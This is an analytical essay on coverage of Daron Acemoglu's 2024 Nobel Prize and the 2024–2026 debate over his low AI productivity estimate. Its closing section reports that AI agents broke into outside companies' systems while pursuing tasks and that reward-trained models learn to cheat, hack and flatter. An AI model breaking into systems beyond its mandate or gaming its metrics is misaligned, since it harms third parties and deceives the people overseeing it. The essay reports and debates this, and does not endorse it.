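The universities had good reason to bring up AI, since their new laureates were working on it. Brown and Mayor's article for MIT Sloan, published on the day of the award, offered six "recent insights" from the laureates. Four were about AI, automation or digital advertising, one about public spending on research, and the last about the price cap on Russian oil. None was about colonial institutions, although the article's opening paragraph correctly gave the Academy's reason for the prize.

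The economist David Autor, who works with both men, made the connection more directly in MIT Blueprint Labs' *Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Blueprint Labs Affiliates, Receive 2024 Nobel Prize* (2024). He argued that if institutions built centuries ago still shape the world, decisions made "at the dawn of the AI era" will matter enormously too. This is a reasonable inference from the colonial research, but it concerns how long the effects of choices last. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy could accept it as easily as someone who thinks AI is overrated.

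Editors could also reuse older interviews. On the day of the announcement, The Ink (2024) republished a conversation with Acemoglu as *Brand-new Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu on how democracy can prevail*, and told readers that it predated the prize. Much of the introduction and the first question were about faith in technology, although the new title mentioned democracy instead. Acemoglu described his position in the interview as "cautious, conditional optimism", meaning that technology can bring prosperity to most people, but only if societies make the right choices about it.

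The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore ran another interview with Acemoglu under the label "Nobel Prize in Economics". Pagano's *Interview with Daron Acemoglu* likewise stated that the conversation took place before the award. It covered AI, cryptocurrencies and sustainable investing, but not the prize-winning research. Acemoglu called much of what people say about AI exaggerated, but also said that AI was advancing rapidly and would affect many sectors. He answered "Neither" when asked whether he was optimistic or pessimistic about the future.

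### Three prizes, one message?

The economics prize came a week after two other Nobel prizes had recognized work on AI. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the physics prize for discoveries behind machine learning with artificial neural networks. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half the chemistry prize for AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins. Some writers saw the economics award as the third in this series.

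On the day of the prize, a post on the blog Market Designer, *Nobel prize in economics to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James A. Robinson* (2024), noted that part of the laureates' work, above all *Power and Progress*, fitted well with the other two prizes. Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued in *Nobel Prizes and AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the three awards "send a remarkable message from the Nobel Committee". In his reading, Hassabis represents what AI can achieve, Hinton its dangers and Acemoglu the way forward.

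The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards all three prizes, but a separate committee prepares each one, so no single Nobel Committee could have sent the message. The committees could in principle have coordinated, so the Academy's own documents are better evidence. Its physics citation names machine learning, but its economics documents never mention AI. Rotenberg links the economics prize to AI through *Power and Progress* and a speech Acemoglu gave at UNESCO, and the Academy gave neither as a reason for the award.

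The award can also be explained without AI. The best-known paper behind it was published in 2001, and AFP reported that Acemoglu had been a favourite for the 2024 prize.

It would also have been a confusing message. Hinton wants people to worry about "how we stop these things getting control over us", while Acemoglu had just told Bloomberg that the models couldn't reliably do most office work. Both are warnings, and both men could support regulation, but they disagree about how capable AI is likely to become.

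*Nobel Laureates on the Future of AI*, a blog post from Cambridge Judge Business School, made the connection more carefully. It proposed that at least three of the prizes "could be said to inform" debates about technology and AI, but acknowledged that the economists' major contribution was on institutions and that their focus on technology was more recent. This is defensible because it is a claim about what the winners can contribute, not about why they won.

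Rich (2024) missed that distinction in *Lessons from this year's Nobel Prize recipients*, a column for a society of media psychologists, and listed economics among the prizes awarded for work related to AI. Most of Rich's evidence came from *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson's 2012 book. In one of its stories, Elizabeth I refuses a patent for William Lee's knitting machine because she fears it would put people out of work. The story connects institutions with technology, but the harm comes from a ruler who blocks a useful machine, so it doesn't support the claim that a new machine is overrated.

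Other coverage linked AI to only two of the prizes. Issues' *Nobel Prizes Feature Work in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published the day after the economics announcement, named only physics and chemistry. University of Bath's *AI was central to two of 2024's Nobel prize categories* (2024), published the following week, also put the number at two.

In December, the American business magazine Fast Company correctly described the relationship between Acemoglu's Nobel and his fame as a critic of AI hype, in a profile by Jared Newman that also ran in Fast Company Middle East as *Daron Acemoglu thinks AI is solving the wrong problems*. Newman wrote that the two were "not directly related", but reported that Acemoglu himself saw a common thread. Acemoglu thinks societies do better when they emphasise individual rights, and that AI will bring greater returns when it supports human judgement than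 when it tries to replace it. The link is rather thin as Newman presents it, but readers could distinguish the prize from Acemoglu's view of AI. Newman also correctly reported the 4.6% figure as a share of tasks.

### "Nobel laureate" in the headlines of 2025

In an August 2024 article, Shibu introduced Acemoglu as "an award-winning economist" on the strength of a 2019 Global Economy Prize. After October, writers could mention the much better-known Nobel. MIT's December 2024 article was titled "What do we know about the economics of AI?". A shorter version with the same forecast, which Greenspun (2025) quoted on a blog, ran in the March/April 2025 issue of MIT Technology Review under the headline "A Nobel laureate on the economics of artificial intelligence".

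The December article reported that people sometimes regarded Acemoglu and Johnson as sceptics, while the two saw themselves as realists. "I'm trying not to be bearish," Acemoglu told it. On 28 May 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review released a 15-minute video interview, listed in MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Nobel Laureate Busts the AI Hype* (2025). The video's title reflected little of that view. HCAMag took its quotations from this interview, and Business Today ran several of the same ones in July, so what looked like a series of new warnings from a Nobel laureate came partly from one interview.

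None of these headlines is false, since Acemoglu is a Nobel laureate and did think AI was overhyped. The prize is some evidence that he is a good economist, so his views on productivity deserve a hearing. But it is no evidence for the 23% or the 27% in his calculation, which the prize committee did not have to assess. HCAMag made it easy to mistake the prize for support of the estimate, which it attributed to "research by 2024 Nobel Prize laureate Daron Acemoglu" without mentioning what the prize was for. MoneyWeek avoided this by stating at the end of Partridge's interview that Acemoglu won for work on how institutions affect a nation's development.

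Acemoglu was less certain than the headlines suggested. In the interview that Business Today quoted, he called his numbers "just guesses", though he stood by the reasoning. He told Partridge that if AI able to reason like a person arrived in two or three years, as some in the industry predicted, his figures would be "massive underestimates". But industry insiders he respected put the chance of such a system arriving within five to ten years at 10% to 20%, and he thought even that was too high.

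## Objections, replies and later evidence, 2024 to 2026

The first objections to Acemoglu's productivity estimate came in April 2024, the month he released his draft. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing on his blog Marginal Revolution, thought the number too low and blamed the method rather than the inputs. He called the method "misleading altogether" because it ignored most of the ways he expected AI to make people richer.

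### What the formula leaves out

Cowen's main complaint was about new products. Nobody can buy a product at any price before it exists, so its arrival can be worth much more than a small saving on an existing one. He mentioned Character.ai, an app for chatting with invented characters. Acemoglu's formula can't count this value because it only adds up savings on work that people already do.

Acemoglu's draft gave three reasons for leaving out useful new tasks: they are hard to measure, the tech industry was concentrating on automation and advertising instead, and getting more of them might take new institutions and regulation. These reasons explain why he had no figure, but they don't justify treating it as zero and calling the total an upper bound. His own account of history makes the omission look large. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (Conversations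 with Tyler, July 2026), he told Cowen that new tasks account for about 40% to 50% of the work Americans do today. Those tasks built up over many decades, so ten years should add much less, but still more than zero.

Acemoglu leaves out improvements in how well machines do the tasks they already do, because he says generative AI affects different work. That reason is weak. The transformer, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, also helps to steer cars, control robots and detect card fraud. The omission also matters for wages, since such improvements always raise them in his own model.

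Cowen's point about weak firms is harder to answer. International trade raises productivity partly by driving the worst firms out of business, and he expects AI to do the same. Under Hulten's theorem, the gain from moving workers between firms is negligible, but if a badly run firm survives for years beside a well-run one, moving staff to the better firm produces a real gain.

Cowen objected to applying the ten-year limit to science. He wrote that if the big gains arrive in years ten to fifteen, the paper is misleading even if its words are literally defensible. This seems too harsh, since any forecast needs an end date, but it is a good reason to quote the 0.66% only with its ten-year limit. When the two talked in 2026, Acemoglu pointed out that mRNA technology and the GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, which impress him most, predate AI, though that is weak evidence about the drugs of the next decade.

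### The same formula with other inputs

An economist can accept the formula and still get a large gain. In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into it and got 6.8% over ten years. Aghion shared the economics Nobel in 2025, so laureates from two successive years disagree about the effect of AI by a factor of ten. (Aghion's prize was for work on how innovation drives growth.)

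The inputs below come from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from MIT's Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs. The last column shows the ten-year gain Acemoglu would have found if he had changed only that input.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's gain with only this changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
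| Share of that work worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |
| **TFP gain per year** | **0.066 points** | **0.68 points** | |

The larger annual figure is close to what Cowen had in mind, since he thought 0.71 points a year plausible.

Most of the gap comes from the first two rows. Aghion and Bunel's 60% is somewhat high, since even Eloundou and colleagues' top figure was 56% of tasks. But Acemoglu's result more than doubles when his 23%, the weakest of his four numbers, is raised to 50%.

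Acemoglu's figure for the savings may also be low, though the savings matter less. In a later article, Aghion and Bunel noted that the gain in the customer service experiment grew to about 25% after three months. Using 25% in Acemoglu's average would raise the ten-year gain to about 0.8%.

The Stone Center also lists three scenarios that Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues published in 2026. They cover the six years to 2030 and give total gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. The lowest scenario uses inputs very similar to Acemoglu's but reaches his ten-year total in six years.

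Estimates based on how people use AI at work are also higher. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari 2026) compares Acemoglu's calculation with one based on usage records from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In both, AI affects work that accounts for roughly 18–20% of total wages. But Acemoglu relied on experiments in which people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. With the usage data, the estimated productivity gain is 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points a year, compared with Acemoglu's 0.06.

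Adhikari attributes the gap to the speed-up, but in Acemoglu's version of the formula the speed-up can't explain all of it. Working 12 times as fast saves about 92% of the time, and replacing 27% with 92% gives only about 2.3% over ten years. Some of the rest may come from the 23%. Someone who already uses AI for a task has presumably found it worthwhile, so a calculation based on usage may not need that discount. However, usage data are biased because people bring AI the tasks it is good at.

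### Revised up, "but not radically"

Acemoglu was still using his 2024 numbers in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reported Acemoglu's forecast as a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated. The 0.55% matches the first draft's lower estimate, which allows for smaller savings on hard tasks.

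A month later Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he would change the figures. Acemoglu said he would revise the estimate "up a little bit, but not radically". The models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary firms need had developed "pretty sluggishly". He added that agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) might give small firms off-the-shelf software within two or three years, and that this would be a game-changer.

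Cowen used the late 1990s as a benchmark. The computer boom raised productivity growth by at least half a percentage point a year, and he said he would be shocked if AI did less. Acemoglu replied that the boom followed twenty years of investment, and that he expects the same pattern between 2024 and 2034, with one or two very fast years in an otherwise ordinary decade. He may have conceded more than he meant to, because two years at an extra half point would add about 1%, more than his ten-year estimate of 0.66%. The two figures could still be consistent if much of the extra growth came from investment instead of better technology.

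Acemoglu makes his fullest case for slowness in an essay from the same month, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). His example, the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, is a good illustration of how long a working technology can take to become useful. It reached 95% accuracy in 1997, but consumers got very little from it for two decades because of company takeovers, misjudged markets and poor compatibility. Acemoglu concedes, however, that AI agents might be able to write the software needed to make them useful, which Dragon couldn't do.

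According to Huxiu's summary of the essay, AI will be able to completely replace less than 5% of work in the next ten years. The 2024 forecast had a similar figure, 4.6%, but it included tasks that AI only speeds up, and its ten-year period began in 2024.

### The forecast against the evidence

Acemoglu assumed that AI would save only 7% of labour costs on hard tasks, such as giving advice. Jason Furman, who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, argues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that AI can now do a great deal of such work. He believes about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. That would cut staffing by around 70%, before counting the cost of the AI. This is one man's judgement, and many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it.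 He also treats deciding what the council should do in future as a separate, more important question. Even so, 7% now looks much too low for work of this kind.

The correction changes Acemoglu's total less than one might expect. If AI saved 70% of labour costs on every hard task in his calculation, the ten-year gain would still be just under 1%, because those tasks make up just over 1% of the economy's work. If it saved 70% on every exposed task, easy or hard, and half of them were worth automating, the gain would be about 3.7%. So the forecast depends mainly on how widely firms use AI, and Acemoglu thinks adoption has been slow.

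Economists disagree about whether AI's productivity gains are visible yet. Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that they were not, but changed that view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the US data. In July Acemoglu repeated Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and said the same was true of AI so far. In October the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo also saw no sign of AI in productivity growth and no financial payoff outside the tech industry, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

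The gain Acemoglu forecasts, 0.066 percentage points a year, would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations and revisions in the data. Flat productivity growth would fit his forecast, but it would also fit a slow start to a much larger gain. A lasting rise of half a point or more would be strong evidence against his forecast, provided that economists could rule out other causes. They would also need to separate TFP from output per hour, which can rise just because firms have bought more equipment.

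Cowen also cited Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation and fast-growing revenue. These are signs that customers value the product, but they don't measure TFP, which depends on how much more customers can produce with the same resources. An insurer that pays almost as much for AI software as it saves in wages adds a lot to the seller's revenue and very little to productivity. Share prices reflect expected profits, which can come from market power as well as from better technology, so neither a rise nor a crash in AI shares would settle whether Acemoglu is right. Test scores measure what a model *can* do, whether or not any firm has found a use for it. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs until about 2034.

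### The Economist's attack

On 17 August 2026 The Economist published "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, describes the article as an attack on Acemoglu's work on institutions and on AI. Mindel had also often criticised the quality of the settler mortality data, but still sided with Acemoglu.

Acemoglu said The Economist's article "feels like a hit piece", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*. The Economist then printed a letter from him, which Yıldız (2026) reported in Turkish in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*. Acemoglu wrote that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, then it was the magazine's criticism that was unconvincing.

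One unnamed economist in the article accused Acemoglu of using his models to support "populist policies that have been tried before and failed". Maliranta (2026), in *Acemoglulla on asiaa*, objected that the harshest claims were all anonymous. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) attributed the attack to Acemoglu's concern for workers, while Knuchel (2026), in *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*, attributed it to his views on AI and liberalism. They may be right about the magazine's motive, but that doesn't affect whether the data are good.

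The Economist named one critic, Noah Smith, and quoted a tweet of his without interviewing him. Smith thought the magazine's criticisms were usually justified but not enough to discredit Acemoglu, since most leading economists have some shaky papers. He then raised a better objection of his own, asking how automation can make up for an ageing population if it barely raises productivity. In a 2026 paper with Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, Acemoglu found that low birth rates go with faster growth in GDP per working-age adult, and argued that a shortage of young workers pushes firms towards labour-saving technology. Yet he also warns that such technology can lower wages without raising productivity much.

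Acemoglu had partly answered this in July, when Cowen asked him a similar question. He said automation is useful where workers are scarce, and harmful where firms automate too much and create too few new tasks. That largely answers the point about wages, because a machine that fills an empty post displaces nobody, but it doesn't answer the point about productivity. Acemoglu still needs to explain why he expects so little from AI if labour-saving technology did so much for growth in the past.

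### Objections to the warnings about power

The productivity estimate could be much too low without weakening the warnings about power. A larger gain might even make them more urgent, because a more valuable technology gives its owners more money and influence. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that the biggest AI companies fit his idea of an extractive institution almost perfectly, with concentrated ownership, influence over their regulators and a business that profits from people's data and attention.

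Cowen objects that the market is too competitive for power to concentrate in a few companies. Many large American firms already use open models, which anyone can download and run, and these are not far behind the best private ones. He expects the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity. Acemoglu gave an outcome like this a probability of about 30%, a number he admitted to making up. He replied that investors, who can be wrong, are valuing the leading companies as if a few winners will take most of the market. Even in the more competitive outcome, much of the profit might go to chip makers such as Nvidia, so competition between models would not necessarily spread power very far.

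Cowen also asked what "pro-worker AI", Acemoglu's name for AI that lets people do new or more sophisticated work, would mean in practice, and whether a regulator would inspect how every company uses its software. Acemoglu said he had never wanted that. He wants the industry to change its aims, with public policy in a supporting role. Even Jacobin, which defended him, called his proposals "all too vague". That criticism is fair to what he says about the industry's aims, but less fair to his policies. Dhaka Courier reports that the 2026 version of the programme adds antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise to the earlier list of taxes, subsidies and limits on surveillance.

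### "Distorted intelligence"

In September 2026 Acemoglu wrote about AI systems that break rules. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, an outside company, while pursuing a task, and Anthropic's had also broken into external systems. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) blames the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for scoring well on a measure such as tasks completed or users' approval. Because these measures are imperfect, the model can learn to cheat or flatter to raise its score. Companies also retrain the whole model for each new skill, which may distort its behaviour elsewhere, though he says nobody can know this for sure. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and recommends measures that are harder to game and models that work only within a clearly defined field, such as law.

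Acemoglu now describes AI capabilities as "developing fast", and compares the best models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes. This view is quite different from the claim that AI can do only 5% of jobs. He still sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control.

In early October Acemoglu posted seven questions about AI on X, and the economist Joshua Gans answered each one. Gans had earlier written, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, that the account of power and persuasion was the most interesting contribution of *Power and Progress*. Acemoglu's first question was whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) replied that it can be both, and that AI safety researchers have worried about this combination for years. He is right that the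 two go together, since an agent has to be very capable to break into another company's systems.

Gans mainly objected to restricting models to safe fields, which he thinks would stop people from discovering what AI is good for and leave the experiments to a few. If governments had restricted AI this way from the start, he wrote, most people would never have used it. He would rather deal with harm as it appears, as societies do with flawed people, though he admitted he was biased because strict rules would probably ban a start-up of his own. One weakness of the comparison with people is that thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day, while the damage a single reckless employee does is limited.

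Gans also thought the plan resembled the top-down control that Acemoglu criticises in his latest book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* The resemblance is more awkward because Acemoglu argues, in discussing his second question, that if AI matters as much as its makers say, democratic institutions should choose its direction instead of leaving it to experts. But under the plan, someone would have to decide which fields are safe for which models, and much of that work is technical.
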